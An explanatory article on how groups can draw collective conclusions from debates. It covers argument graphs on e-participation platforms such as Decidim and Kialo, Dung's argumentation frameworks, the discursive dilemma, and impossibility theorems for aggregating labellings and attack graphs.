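# Turning debates into collective conclusions: argumentation models, aggregation methods and their weaknesses

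## What does it mean to draw a collective conclusion from a debate?

Collective argumentation is the study of how a group can draw one shared conclusion from a debate when its members disagree about the arguments. It borrows from two older fields. Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies which arguments in a conflict can be accepted together. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how voting and similar procedures combine individual views into a group view. Much of the practical interest comes from e-participation platforms, websites where residents propose, discuss and vote on public decisions. These sites collect people's reasons as well as their votes, and someone then has to interpret both.

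A debate from Barcelona shows the kind of material a collective conclusion is drawn from. A proposal on the city's participatory platform, which runs on the open-source program Decidim, called for free entrance to Park Güell. *Citizen support aggregation methods for participatory platforms* (Serramia, Ganzer and colleagues, 2019) reproduces part of the exchange. An argument in favour of free entrance has one like and five dislikes, and a reply to it has two likes and no dislikes. A separate argument against free entrance has one like and one dislike.

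This small exchange contains everything the methods in this field work with: arguments, links between them, and opinions about them. Arguments and links make up a debate graph. A link is an attack when one argument counts against another, and a support when it counts in favour. The proposal under debate is the target, and arguments can attack or support it too. Decidim users could mark a first-level comment as for, against or neutral, but the software recorded every reply as neutral, so it is unclear from the data alone whether the reply about Park Güell attacks or supports the argument above it. Serramia and colleagues read it as a rebuttal. They generally treated replies on the site as attacks, since most threads there grew out of counter-argument.

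None of these ten votes is about whether entrance should be free. When the comments are sorted by popularity, the reply comes first, although the software counts it as neither for nor against the proposal. The argument in favour comes last. Its five dislikes don't necessarily show opposition to the proposal, because a resident who wants free entrance may still dislike a poor argument for it.

Most debates on the site provided even less information from which to draw a conclusion. Barcelona's consultation on its municipal action plan drew more than 40,000 participants and 10,860 proposals. Serramia and colleagues found that 5,199 of the proposals had at least one comment, and only 1,102 had comments that anyone had liked or disliked. Excluding proposals with only neutral comments left 910, about 8% of the total.

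### What the platforms collect and display

Decidim still stores much the same material. Version 0.29.7 keeps each comment with its alignment (in favour, neutral or against) and its counts of up- and downvotes. Readers can sort comments by rating, date or amount of discussion, and can nest replies four levels deep, according to Decidim's *Comments*, a page of the software's manual. The outcome depends on which component the city has switched on. Under the settings in Decidim's *Proposals*, residents vote on the proposals directly, administrators can set the number of votes a proposal needs to be accepted, and officials can publish an answer. The arguments in the comments do not affect the vote total. The component in Decidim's *Debates* is for discussion without voting or ranking, and a debate ends when somebody closes it by typing a conclusion into a text box. If a resident opened the debate,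 only that resident can close it.

Better Reykjavik, which the non-profit Citizens Foundation launched in Iceland's capital in 2010, has no comment threads. Your Priorities' *Betri Reykjavík*, the site's current home page, describes how people instead add independent points for and against each idea. Users vote both ideas and points up or down, and the city receives a ranked list of ideas with the most popular points on each side, according to Citizens Foundation's *Better Reykjavik*. The foundation counts 30,000 registered users, 10,000 ideas and 21,000 points, or roughly two points per idea. It credits the format with keeping debate civil. However, a resident who can refute a popular point cannot attach the refutation to it, and can only add another point to the opposite column.

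The city has since moved some of this work off the platform. My Neighbourhood, the budgeting programme that used it, ran from 2011 to 2023 and may restart, according to Citizens Foundation's *My Neighbourhood* (2024). When the city looked for savings in spring 2025, it collected 265 proposals through its own Consultation Portal. Reykjavík City's *Diverse proposals for better use of time and funds in the city* names the six officials who were to read them and compile the key findings. Having a small group read and summarise contributions is still a common way to draw one conclusion from them.

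Kialo has the richest links of the four platforms. A discussion there is a tree with a thesis at the top, and every claim below it is a pro or a con of the claim directly above. In the classroom edition, participants rate each claim's impact from 0 to 4. Kialo Edu's *About Voting* defines impact as veracity plus relevance, so one number covers both how convincing a claim is and how much it bears on the claim above. The thesis gets a separate vote on its veracity alone. Voting is off until an administrator enables it. The default display is then the average of all votes on each claim, as Kialo Edu's *Understanding Perspectives* explains, but a reader can switch to the votes of one person or one group. The mode described in Kialo Edu's *Guided Voting* flags a pair of claims for review if a student rates both a con and the claim it opposes as strong. This check covers only a single voter's ratings,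 although the group averages, which readers see by default, can conflict in the same way.

On Polis, participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, classes these statements as independent inputs, meaning that nothing records whether one answers another. Polis sorts voters into opinion groups by their voting patterns and displays a map of the groups, along with the statements that all of them share. De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum (2026), in *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy*, accordingly list Kialo as "dialectical" and Polis as "aggregative". Oddly, the more extensive statistical analysis of votes is done on Polis, which has no links to use, while Kialo has a full tree of links and does little more than average the votes.

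### Which arguments can stand together

Popularity is a poor guide to whether an argument holds up, because that depends on whether the objections to it have been answered. A comment with a hundred likes may have a reply with ninety likes that refutes it. Accounting for this requires a model in which accepting or rejecting one argument affects whether others are accepted.

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced the standard model, the argumentation framework, in 1995. It is a pair (*A*, *R*), where *A* is a set of arguments and *R* lists which argument attacks which. The model does not represent what the arguments are about. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (Awad, Booth and colleagues, 2014) illustrates it with a murder case. The first argument is that the suspect should be presumed innocent. The second, evidence that he was at the crime scene, attacks the first.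 The third is evidence that he was at a party that day. Since he cannot have been in both places, the second and third arguments attack each other. The framework therefore has three arguments and three attacks.

A labelling marks every argument as in (accepted), out (rejected) or undecided. In a complete labelling, an argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out, and out exactly when at least one attacker is in. Every other argument is undecided. The murder case has three complete labellings.

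| Position | Alibi | Crime-scene evidence | Presumption of innocence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the alibi | in | out | in |
| Believe the evidence | out | in | out |
| Suspend judgment | undecided | undecided | undecided |

Three arguments with three possible labels allow 27 labellings, but only three follow the rules, because the label given to the alibi determines the other two. If the alibi is accepted, the crime-scene evidence has an accepted attacker and must be out, so the presumption of innocence, whose only attacker is the evidence, must be in. Rejecting the alibi requires accepting the evidence, which puts the presumption out. If the alibi is undecided, the evidence and the presumption must be undecided too. A detective who accepted the alibi, rejected the evidence and still rejected the presumption of innocence would break the rules, because she would have accepted no argument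 that attacks it.

The same positions can be written as sets of accepted arguments. A preferred extension is a set of arguments that do not attack one another and that together answer every attack on them, and it is not contained in any larger set of this kind. The alibi and the presumption of innocence together form a preferred extension. The crime-scene evidence forms one on its own, because it attacks the alibi in return and conflicts with both other arguments, so neither can be added. The presumption of innocence alone is not a preferred extension, because only the alibi answers the evidence's attack on it. Suspending judgment on everything accepts no arguments, so it corresponds to no preferred extension here, even though its labelling is complete.

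Dung's frameworks have attacks but no supports. The alibi helps the presumption of innocence only by defeating the evidence against it. People in a public debate often want to support a proposal directly by giving another reason for it, and a graph made only of attacks has no link for that. Serramia and colleagues therefore use graphs with both attacks and supports (which they call defences) to analyse the Barcelona debates.

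### From many opinions to one

Each complete labelling is a position that a reasonable person could hold, and reasonable people will hold different ones. Awad and colleagues imagine three detectives working on the murder case. One believes the alibi and the other two believe the crime-scene evidence. To reach a collective conclusion, the detectives need an aggregation rule, which is a function that takes every participant's opinion, here a labelling, and returns one collective opinion. The most obvious rule gives each argument separately the label that most participants chose. Here it labels the alibi out, the crime-scene evidence in and the presumption of innocence out, each by two votes to one.

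This result is a complete labelling, so it satisfies collective rationality, the requirement that the collective labelling obey the same consistency rules as the individual ones. On other graphs, the same aggregation rule can produce a combination of labels that no consistent person could hold, a version of what social choice theorists call the discursive dilemma.

Social choice theory has a stock of further requirements for judging a rule. In the form that Awad and colleagues give them for labellings, the main ones are these:

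- Anonymity: the outcome stays the same if participants swap labellings among themselves.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no participant whose labelling is the outcome in every case.
- Unanimity: if everybody submits the same labelling, that labelling is the outcome.
- Monotonicity: if some participants switch to the label that an argument already has collectively, the argument keeps that label.
- Independence: the result on one argument depends only on the votes about that argument.

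Most of these conditions seem obvious, but the third label, "undecided", complicates even unanimity. Suppose half the participants label an argument "in" and the other half label it "out". "Undecided" might seem a fair compromise, although nobody chose it. Supportiveness, a stricter condition than unanimity, rules this out by requiring that at least one participant gave the argument its collective label. Whether that is a good thing depends on whether "undecided" means a halfway point between yes and no or a separate view.

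Independence is the requirement most open to doubt. Combined with anonymity, it means that an argument's collective label can depend only on how many people labelled that argument in, out or undecided. Scores on today's platforms are similar, since a like count on Decidim or an average rating on Kialo comes from the votes on one comment, regardless of what happens to the comments around it. But the reason for drawing attacks between arguments is that arguments depend on one another, so Awad and colleagues call the need for independence questionable. They still study it, partly because it has helped researchers in neighbouring fields work out when voters gain nothing by misreporting their views.

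### What to combine, and for what purpose

*Collective argumentation* (Bodanza, Tohmé and Auday, 2017) organises its survey of the field around the questions of what to aggregate and how to aggregate it. What to aggregate has to be settled first, because a debate produces several kinds of material and a method has to start from one of them. There are four main candidates for this starting point.

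The detectives combined their judgments, which were different labellings of the same graph. But people may also disagree about the graph itself. A detective who knows that the party was next door to the crime scene will deny that the alibi and the evidence conflict, and the team then has to combine several graphs into one before anybody can label it. Where participants give likes, stars or impact ratings, a method can combine these numbers into a score for each argument. A method can also keep whole viewpoints intact, such as "he was at the party and should be presumed innocent" and "he was at the scene", and the group then chooses between them or reports both.

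This choice can change the verdict. Serramia and colleagues applied one method based on numbers and another based on labels to the 910 usable Barcelona debates. Even under a generous definition of agreement, the two methods reached different verdicts on about 4% of the proposals. The numerical method gave no verdict on another 5% because those debates lacked relevant opinions.

The purpose of the result matters just as much. In a decision, the group accepts the target proposal, rejects it or declares itself undecided. A summary of opinion shows who thinks what. Grossi uses this distinction to separate LiquidFeedback, which adds voting to discussion, from Polis and AllOurIdeas, which only gather and present opinion. Decisions and summaries have to meet different standards. Grossi asks that a summary represent the participants fairly, much as a parliament should represent a population, and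 a summary can do that without resolving any disagreement. "Two detectives believe the evidence and one believes the alibi" is a good summary, but the team would still have to decide whether to charge the suspect.

A city that wants a decision could ignore the arguments and hold a vote on the proposal. Reykjavik did this for its neighbourhood budgets. Residents debated ideas on one system and then cast binding votes on another, so an argument counted only to the extent that it had persuaded people before the vote. This is a reasonable approach, and any more elaborate method has to improve on it. Serramia and colleagues have the modest aim of informing the debate while it is still running. They would display the combined score next to each proposal, in the hope that residents who disagree with it will read the arguments and post their own. Some errors that would be unacceptable in a binding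 verdict are tolerable in a score used this way.

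## Why can a majority vote on each argument contradict itself?

Majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another because different people may make up the majority on each question. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of a court deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges vote as follows.

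| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the law correctly, yet the court finds, by two votes to one on each question, that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. Only Judge 3 accepts both premises, so the other two judges vote against liability.

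List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, because either way of voting goes against a majority. If the court votes on the two premises and derives the verdict from them, the defendant is liable although two of the three judges disagree. If it votes on liability alone, the defendant is not liable although each premise has majority support. The conflict is sharper in another of their examples, where three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. The sacrifice makes sense if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though each condition has a two-to-one majority.

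*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) traces the court case to work by the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager in 1986, with a precursor from 1921. It explains that majority voting can produce a contradiction when the questions involve three or more statements that cannot all be true, although any smaller selection could be. "There was a valid contract", "the defendant broke it" and "the defendant is not liable" are three such statements. Majority voting cannot produce a contradiction if the questions are unconnected or connected only in pairs.

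### List and Pettit's theorem

Replacing majority voting with a similar rule does not solve the problem. List and Pettit consider a group of two or more people who judge a set of propositions. The set includes two basic propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. Each person's judgments are complete (she accepts every proposition or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows from what she accepts). No aggregation rule can guarantee collective judgments with these same properties while meeting all of the following conditions:

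- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of judgments that such people could hold.
- Anonymity: as before, it makes no difference who holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the collective judgment on a proposition depends only on which people accept that proposition, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.

The proof uses the court example, with P standing for "there was a valid contract" and Q for "the defendant broke it". Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters matters, so the group must treat any two propositions with equal support alike. P, Q and the negation of "P and Q" have two supporters each, so the court must accept all three or none. Accepting all three would be contradictory. If the court accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, but the court has not accepted P.

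Larger odd groups face the same problem when the extra members come in pairs, one accepting both P and Q and the other accepting neither. In an even group, half the members can accept "P and Q" while the other half accept its negation, and the group must then accept both statements or neither.

The proof does not use a 50% threshold. List shows that requiring more than two thirds of the votes for any finding prevents contradictions in cases like this one. But every finding here has exactly two thirds of the votes, so the court would decide nothing under that rule.

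### The same contradiction among arguments

Attacks between arguments can connect them in the same way. Let *a* be the argument that the defendant did not break the contract, and *a′* the argument that the defendant did. Let *b* be the argument that no valid contract existed, and *b′* that one did. The arguments *a* and *a′* attack each other, as do *b* and *b′*. Both *a* and *b* attack a fifth argument, *c*, that the defendant must pay damages. Caminada and Pigozzi's *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation* translates a vote on a bank bailout in much the same way, and Awad and colleagues use this five-argument graph in one of their proofs. Each judge's opinions are now a complete labelling of the graph.

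| | *a* (no breach) | *a′* (breach) | *b* (no contract) | *b′* (contract) | *c* (damages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | in | out | out | in | out |
| Judge 2 | out | in | in | out | out |
| Judge 3 | out | in | out | in | in |
| Majority | out | in | out | in | out |

The majority rejects *a*, *b* and *c*. But only *a* and *b* attack *c*, and in a complete labelling an argument must be in if all its attackers are out, so the collective labelling is not complete. Judges 1 and 2 both reject *c*, but each relies on an argument that the other two judges reject.

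The judges used the same rule as the three detectives, argument-wise plurality voting. Rahwan and Tohmé studied it in 2010, and Awad and colleagues later extended the analysis. The rule satisfies anonymity, non-dictatorship, unanimity, supportiveness, monotonicity and independence. It also treats all arguments alike and all three labels alike. It gives no result when labels tie for the most votes. Awad and colleagues consider this a minor inconvenience, but they take the rule's failure to guarantee collective rationality much more seriously.

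Even so, plurality voting preserves one part of collective rationality, because the group never accepts both an argument and its attacker. Suppose *y* attacks *x*. Everyone who accepts *x* must reject *y*, and everyone who accepts *y* must reject *x*. If the group accepts *y*, then *y* has more acceptances than rejections, so *x* has more rejections than acceptances and the group cannot accept it.

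The other parts can all fail. A rejected argument may have no accepted attacker, as in the court. An undecided argument may have an accepted attacker, or may have no undecided attacker to justify its label. An accepted argument may have an undecided attacker, which can happen with seven voters on the court's graph. Three accept *a′*, *b′* and *c*. The other four are undecided about *b* and *b′*, and two of them accept *a* while two accept *a′*. The group accepts *c* with three votes, against two for "out" and two for "undecided". But it is undecided about *b*, which attacks *c*, by four votes to three.

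### What no voting rule on labellings can do

Awad and colleagues proved four impossibility theorems about aggregation rules in general. Each theorem shows that, for some argumentation framework and every group of a certain size, no rule can meet a particular list of conditions.

| Number of voters | Conditions that no rule can meet together |
|---|---|
| Divisible by three | Universal domain, anonymity, strong systematicity |
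| Even | Universal domain, anonymity, strong systematicity, collective rationality |
| Even | Universal domain, anonymity, weak systematicity, collective rationality, unanimity |
| Divisible by three | No-tie universal domain, anonymity, weak systematicity, collective rationality, supportiveness |

Universal domain here means that the rule gives a result for every combination of complete labellings. The no-tie version exempts combinations in which labels tie for the most votes on some argument. Weak systematicity requires two arguments with identical votes to get the same collective label. Strong systematicity also requires the labels to be interchangeable. If every voter swaps "in" and "undecided", for example, those labels must also be swapped in the result.

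Strong systematicity is easier to doubt than the weak systematicity used in the theorem for even groups, because the strong version prevents a rule from treating "undecided" as a compromise between the other two labels. Suppose *a* and *b* attack each other and both attack *c*. Half the voters accept *a* and the other half accept *b*, so everybody rejects *c*. Unanimity and the independence included in weak systematicity together require the group to reject *c* too. But *a* and *b* have equal support, so they must get the same label. They cannot both be accepted, since they attack each other, and if neither is accepted, *c* has no accepted attacker and cannot be rejected.

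That proof still depends on a tie, but the court example proves the theorem with supportiveness without one. The arguments *a*, *b* and *c* each have one vote for "in" and two for "out", so anonymity and weak systematicity require the same collective label for all three. They cannot all be "in", because *a* attacks *c*, or all be "out", because *c* would then have no accepted attacker. That leaves "undecided", which supportiveness excludes because no judge is undecided about any argument. Replacing each judge with the same number of identical judges extends the proof to any group whose size is divisible by three.

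These theorems do not cover groups of five or seven, where plurality voting can still fail. For example, if two voters agree with Judge 1, two with Judge 2 and one with Judge 3, the group rejects *a* and *b* by three votes to two and *c* by four votes to one.

### Letting the group stay undecided

Without supportiveness, the court could satisfy collective rationality by labeling everything "undecided". Caminada and Pigozzi's three operators all use this option. They are designed so that no member has to defend a group position that contradicts her own beliefs. Majority voting cannot guarantee this, even when its results are consistent.

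They describe the sceptical operator as a meeting with a chair, who proceeds in two steps:

1. The chair accepts an argument if every member accepts it and rejects it if every member rejects it. All other arguments are undecided.
2. The chair looks for positions that the group cannot justify. These are accepted arguments with an attacker that is not out, and rejected arguments with no accepted attacker. The chair changes them to "undecided" and repeats the check until no such positions remain, because each change can remove the justification for another position.

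The credulous operator's first step is more permissive. The chair accepts an argument if at least one member accepts it and nobody rejects it, and rejects an argument if at least one member rejects it and nobody accepts it. The second step is the same. The super-credulous operator adds a third step, in which the chair accepts an undecided argument if all its attackers are rejected and rejects it if at least one attacker is accepted. The chair also repeats this step until nothing changes.

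In the court, at least one judge accepts each argument and at least one rejects it, so all five arguments are undecided after the first step, whichever version the chair uses. The second step removes nothing, and the third adds nothing because every argument has an undecided attacker and none has an accepted one. All three operators therefore leave the court undecided about everything, including the contract and the breach, on which it has majorities of two to one.

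The operators give different results when some members are undecided. Suppose one judge is sure there was a breach but has no view on the contract, while another is sure of the contract but has no view on the breach. Neither has a view on damages. The sceptical operator leaves everything undecided. The credulous operator accepts *a′* and *b′* and rejects *a* and *b*, but remains undecided about *c*. The super-credulous operator also accepts *c*, a conclusion neither judge had reached alone, because both its attackers are now rejected.

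One dissenter can undo this. If a third judge denies the breach and has no view on the contract, the group becomes undecided about *a* and *a′*. The chair initially rejects *c*, since the new judge rejects it and nobody accepts it. The second step removes that rejection because *c* has no accepted attacker, so *c* is undecided again. Even a thousand judges who were sure of the breach would not change this, because the operators depend only on which labellings people submit, not on how many people submit each one.

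The group can end up undecided even about an argument on which all its members agree. If the original court had only Judges 1 and 2, both would reject damages, one because there was no breach and the other because there was no contract. The group would be undecided about both reasons, so it could not justify rejecting *c* and would be undecided about that too. The operators satisfy unanimity when everybody submits the same complete labelling, but they do not preserve agreement on a single argument. Caminada and Pigozzi accept this because members may agree on a conclusion for reasons that cancel each other out.

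Adding more people does not help. Suppose every member submits a preferred labelling, meaning one that accepts as many arguments as possible, and every preferred labelling has at least one supporter. Caminada and Pigozzi proved that all three operators then give the same result, which depends only on the graph. They find this somewhat reassuring, because in many cases the result is a well-defined position rather than general indecision. On the court's graph, however, the result is "undecided" for every argument. Even where the result is more informative, a city using these operators would get the same answer from any sufficiently diverse public, however many residents held each view.

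### Restricting the voters or the graph

A group that wants decisive results could keep plurality voting and limit the kinds of labelling that people may submit. Awad and colleagues tested this for several standard classes and found that only the grounded labelling, the complete labelling that accepts the fewest arguments, guarantees collective rationality. The guarantee is trivial because every graph has exactly one grounded labelling, so voters cannot disagree.

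If everyone submits a stable labelling, which leaves nothing undecided, the only violation that can still occur in the majority result is a rejected argument with no accepted attacker. This happened in the court, where all three judges submitted stable labellings. Preferred labellings, and semi-stable labellings, which leave as little as possible undecided, offer no more guarantees than complete labellings in general. Asking people to be more decisive therefore does not solve the problem.

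Restricting the graph works better. Awad and colleagues proved that plurality voting always gives a complete labelling if, in each separate part of the graph, the label of any one argument settles all the others. It also does so if each argument has at most one attacker that could be undecided in some complete labelling. The murder case from the previous section meets both conditions, which is why voting gave the three detectives a complete labelling. The court's graph meets neither, because *c* has two attackers that can be disputed independently. Removing the attack from *b* to *c* would be enough to guarantee a complete labelling. But a public proposal will often face two separate objections that people dispute, so few interesting debates are likely to meet either condition.

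Threaded comments are safe if every reply simply attacks the comment above it, but only because such a graph has just one complete labelling. The last reply in each thread has no attacker, so it must be labelled *in*. This settles the label of the comment above it, and so on up to the proposal. Residents who disagree about any comment must therefore be breaking the rules. The labelling model allows reasonable disagreement only where attacks form loops, as they do between *a* and *a′*.

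Contradictions also disappear under a condition that List and Pettit call unidimensional alignment. It holds when an odd number of voters can stand in a row so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all to one side of those who reject it. The person in the middle is then in the majority on every question, so the majority's judgments match hers and must be consistent. The three judges cannot line up like this. Judge 1 alone denies the breach, Judge 2 alone denies the contract and Judge 3 alone finds liability, so all three would need to stand at an end of the row, which has only two ends. Discussion might bring a group closer to alignment, but List regards this as an empirical question whose answer will vary from group to group.

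### The case against independence

Systematicity requires independence and the same criterion for every proposition. A rule can keep independence and give up the common criterion. For instance, the court could find that there was a contract, a breach or liability only if all three judges say so, and otherwise find the opposite. The findings are always consistent, because judges who all accept both premises must also all accept liability. In the example, however, the court would find that there was neither a contract nor a breach. No judge believes this, and on each point two of the three believe the opposite.

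Even this option disappears when the propositions are more densely connected. List reviews theorems showing that if chains of entailment lead from any proposition on the agenda to any other, and the agenda meets a further technical condition, only dictatorships satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, independence and unanimity. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (Nagai and Ono, 2026) extends these results to judgments about what must be the case, all built from a single proposition by repeating the word "necessarily". It requires a rule to respect unanimous judgments and to treat acceptance of a statement and acceptance of its negation symmetrically, which implies independence. Under suitable conditions, only dictatorships again meet these requirements.

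Independence is hard to defend for the court's graph. The labels of *a* and *b* determine the label of *c*, so a judge's vote on *c* adds no information to her other votes. Yet independence requires the group to decide *c* from the votes on *c* alone, so it must count two rejections and ignore that each rests on a reason the majority rejects.

Independence helps protect against misreporting, and it is also easier to justify when the graph is incomplete. A resident may oppose a proposal for a reason that nobody has posted, and a verdict derived only from the posted arguments would ignore that reason. This is a concern when most proposals attract few or no rated comments, as in Barcelona.

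Rules that don't satisfy independence can be both consistent and decisive, but they require further choices. Under a premise-based rule, the court votes on the contract and the breach and then derives *c*, so the defendant pays. The court has to agree on which arguments are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion.

A sequential rule takes the questions in a fixed order and follows the majority on each one unless earlier decisions determine the answer. If the court starts with the contract and the breach, it awards damages. If it starts with damages and then the contract, it rejects damages, finds that there was a contract, and must conclude that there was no breach, although two judges think there was.

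Distance-based rules avoid choosing an order by selecting the consistent position that differs least, in total, from the positions people hold. On the court's five-argument graph, Judge 3's labelling differs from the other two in a total of six places, and Judge 1's and Judge 2's each differ in seven, so the group accepts *c*. But if somebody adds an argument that the defendant owes nothing, which *c* attacks, all three labellings tie with eight differences each. The verdict therefore depends on whether anyone has written out the opposite of *c* as a separate argument.

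Deriving a conclusion from its premises can also override a unanimous vote. A premise-based rule would make the three workers give up their pay rise although all of them oppose it. Caminada and Pigozzi discuss Nehring's proposal that unanimity should prevail when members share a personal interest in the outcome, but can be overridden when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. By this standard, the workers should keep their pay rise. Residents voting on free entrance to a park are closer to the workers than to the judges, so we should be careful about letting a verdict derived from their arguments override their direct votes.

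## What happens when participants disagree about which arguments conflict?

The judges and detectives in the earlier sections disagreed about which arguments to accept, but they all labelled the same graph. Suppose instead that three residents discussing a vacant lot disagree about which arguments attack which. Argument *a* is for turning the lot into a playground, *b* is for a market and *c* is for a garden. Resident 1 thinks that *a* defeats *b* and *b* defeats *c*, but sees no conflict between *a* and *c*. The other two residents draw the attacks differently.

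| | Attacks | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | *a* → *b*, *b* → *c* | *a*, *c* |
| Resident 2 | *b* → *c*, *c* → *a* | *a*, *b* |
| Resident 3 | *c* → *a*, *a* → *b* | *b*, *c* |
| Majority vote on attacks | *a* → *b*, *b* → *c*, *c* → *a* | none |

Two of the three residents accept each argument, and two of the three report each attack. A majority vote on the attacks therefore keeps all of them, and they form a cycle. The only complete labelling of this cycle leaves every argument undecided. Accepting *a* would mean rejecting *b*, which would leave *c* with no accepted attacker, so *c* would be accepted and would defeat *a*. The group therefore accepts no argument under grounded reasoning, the most cautious kind, although each resident accepts two on her own graph.

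A vote on the arguments themselves has the opposite result, accepting all three even though, for each pair, two of the three residents see a conflict. Chen and Endriss, in *Preservation of Semantic Properties in Collective Argumentation*, relate a similar example to the Condorcet paradox, in which one majority prefers *x* to *y*, another *y* to *z*, and a third *z* to *x*.

### Merging by distance

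In *On the Merging of Dung's Argumentation Systems*, Coste-Marquis, Devred and colleagues (2007) were the first to study how to combine several argumentation frameworks into one. They object to voting on accepted arguments because it discards the attacks. In a version of their example adapted to the vacant lot, one resident knows an argument for a garden and an objection that the soil is contaminated, so she rejects the garden. Another knows the objection and a soil test that contradicts it, but he has never heard the argument for the garden. Nobody accepts that argument, so a vote would reject it. When the two residents' graphs are combined, the soil test can defend the argument against the objection.

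Taking the union of everybody's attacks would reveal this defence, but it would also let one person impose an attack on the whole group. If 999 people think that one argument doesn't attack another and a single person thinks it does, the union contains the attack. Coste-Marquis and colleagues propose a more selective method:

1. Expand each graph to include every argument that anybody has mentioned. When a participant has not considered a pair of arguments, she adopts the view of those who have, provided they agree. If they disagree, her graph records that she doesn't know. If nobody has considered both arguments, the method assumes that there is no attack.
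2. Measure how far each possible graph is from each participant's expanded graph. The distance is the number of attacks to add or delete, and a "don't know" costs half an edit either way.
3. Choose the graph with the smallest combined distance. Several graphs may tie.

The group then works out which arguments it can accept from the chosen graph or graphs.

The distances can be combined by adding them up, which favours the majority, or by taking the maximum, which favours a graph that is not too far from anyone. A refinement of the maximum called leximax breaks ties by comparing the second-largest distance, then the third, and so on. In an example with four participants, the sum and the maximum each select two graphs, and leximax selects the one graph they have in common.

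The three residents already share the same arguments, so their graphs need no expansion. Three arguments allow six attacks and therefore 64 graphs. The cycle is one edit away from each resident's graph, for a total of three, and no other graph does as well by any of the three measures. Coste-Marquis and colleagues proved that, when everybody starts with the same arguments, minimising the total distance is equivalent to majority voting on each attack, so a majority vote would also produce the cycle. If an attack is tied, graphs with and without it are equally good.

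They also let the group restrict the search, for example to graphs without cycles, which always give a clear answer about what to accept. With this restriction, the residents' own three graphs tie for first place, each with a total distance of four, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

In a large group, the maximum and leximax can give a single dissenter as much influence as everyone else combined, which is close to the fault that Coste-Marquis and colleagues found with the union. Suppose 999 people think *e* attacks *f*, and one person thinks *f* attacks *e*. Keeping only the attack reported by the 999 would put the dissenter two edits away. Keeping both attacks, or neither, puts everybody one edit away, so these graphs score better on both measures.

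### Quota rules

A simpler approach is to set a quota *q* and accept an attack if at least *q* participants report it. Majority voting is one quota rule. A quota of one, which Chen and Endriss call the nomination rule, accepts every attack that anyone reports. For the three residents, a quota of one or two produces the cycle. A quota of three leaves no attacks, so the group accepts the playground, the market and the garden together.

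A high quota keeps out attacks that lack broad support, but each excluded attack makes it easier to accept the argument it was aimed at.

Chen and Endriss asked what else a rule could preserve when participants disagree about the attacks but agree on something more general, such as whether an argument is acceptable. They assume that everyone reports attacks among the same arguments. Most of their theorems require three basic conditions of a rule. One is independence, applied here to each attack instead of each argument. The other two are:

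- Unanimity: the group accepts every attack that all participants report.
- Groundedness: the group accepts only attacks that at least one participant reports. (This has nothing to do with grounded labellings.)

Every quota rule meets these conditions, as well as anonymity, monotonicity and neutrality, which requires the group to treat two attacks alike if the same people report them. No other rules satisfy all six conditions.

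A set of arguments is admissible if it meets the requirements for a preferred extension, except that a larger admissible set may contain it. A stable extension is the set of arguments that a stable labelling accepts. The ideal extension is the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension.

| What all participants agree on | Conditions on the rule | Arguments needed | Rules that preserve the agreement |
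|---|---|---|---|
| A set has no internal attacks | groundedness | any number | all |
| A set is admissible | basic three, anonymity, monotonicity | at least 4 | only a quota of one |
| A set is a stable extension | none | any number | a quota of one is sufficient |
| An argument is acceptable | basic three | at least 4 | only dictatorships |
| A set is the grounded or ideal extension | basic three | at least 4 | only dictatorships |
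| A set is a complete, preferred or semi-stable extension | basic three | at least 5 | only dictatorships |
| The ideal extension is not empty | basic three | at least 4 | only dictatorships |
| Every preferred extension is stable | basic three | at least 4 | only dictatorships |
| The grounded extension is not empty | neutrality, independence | at least as many as participants | only rules that give somebody a veto |
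| There are no cycles | neutrality, independence | at least as many as participants | only rules that give somebody a veto |

The result on acceptable arguments holds for all six types of extension in the table, whether "acceptable" means belonging to at least one extension or to all of them.

The proof uses two situations in which everyone accepts the same argument. In the first, everyone agrees that *z* attacks *x*. One set of people also reports that *x* attacks *y*, another set reports that *y* attacks *z*, and exactly the people who belong to both sets report that a fourth argument, *w*, attacks *x*. Everyone can accept *y*. But if the group accepts that *x* attacks *y* and *y* attacks *z*, the three arguments form a cycle, and *y* is lost unless the group also accepts that *w* attacks *x*. To preserve the agreement on *y*, the rule must therefore let the people who belong to both sets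 get an attack accepted whenever each full set can.

In the second situation, everybody agrees that *y* attacks *z*, and everybody believes that either *w* or *x* attacks *y*. They all accept *z*, so the group must accept at least one of the attacks on *y*. If some people name *w* and everyone else names *x*, one of the two camps must be able to get its attack accepted. Chen and Endriss show that the rule must treat all attacks alike, so a set of people who can get one attack accepted can do the same for every attack. Any such set with two or more members can then be reduced to a smaller one by dividing everybody into two camps that split the set and keeping only its members in the winning camp. Repeating this eventually leaves one person, who is the dictator.

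The result about vetoes has a shorter proof. If nobody has a veto, then for every participant there is a set of people who can get an attack accepted without her. We can therefore build a cycle of attacks with one attack for each participant, reported only by a set that excludes her. Every participant leaves out at least one attack, so her graph has no cycle and contains an unattacked argument, but the group accepts the whole cycle. The three residents are an example, since each leaves out a different attack.

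Giving somebody a veto does prevent cycles. An oligarchic rule accepts an attack if every member of a fixed group reports it. The residents' quota of three is an oligarchy that includes everybody. A less extreme version requires both a majority and the approval of certain people. If Resident 1 has the veto under that version, the outcome is her own graph.

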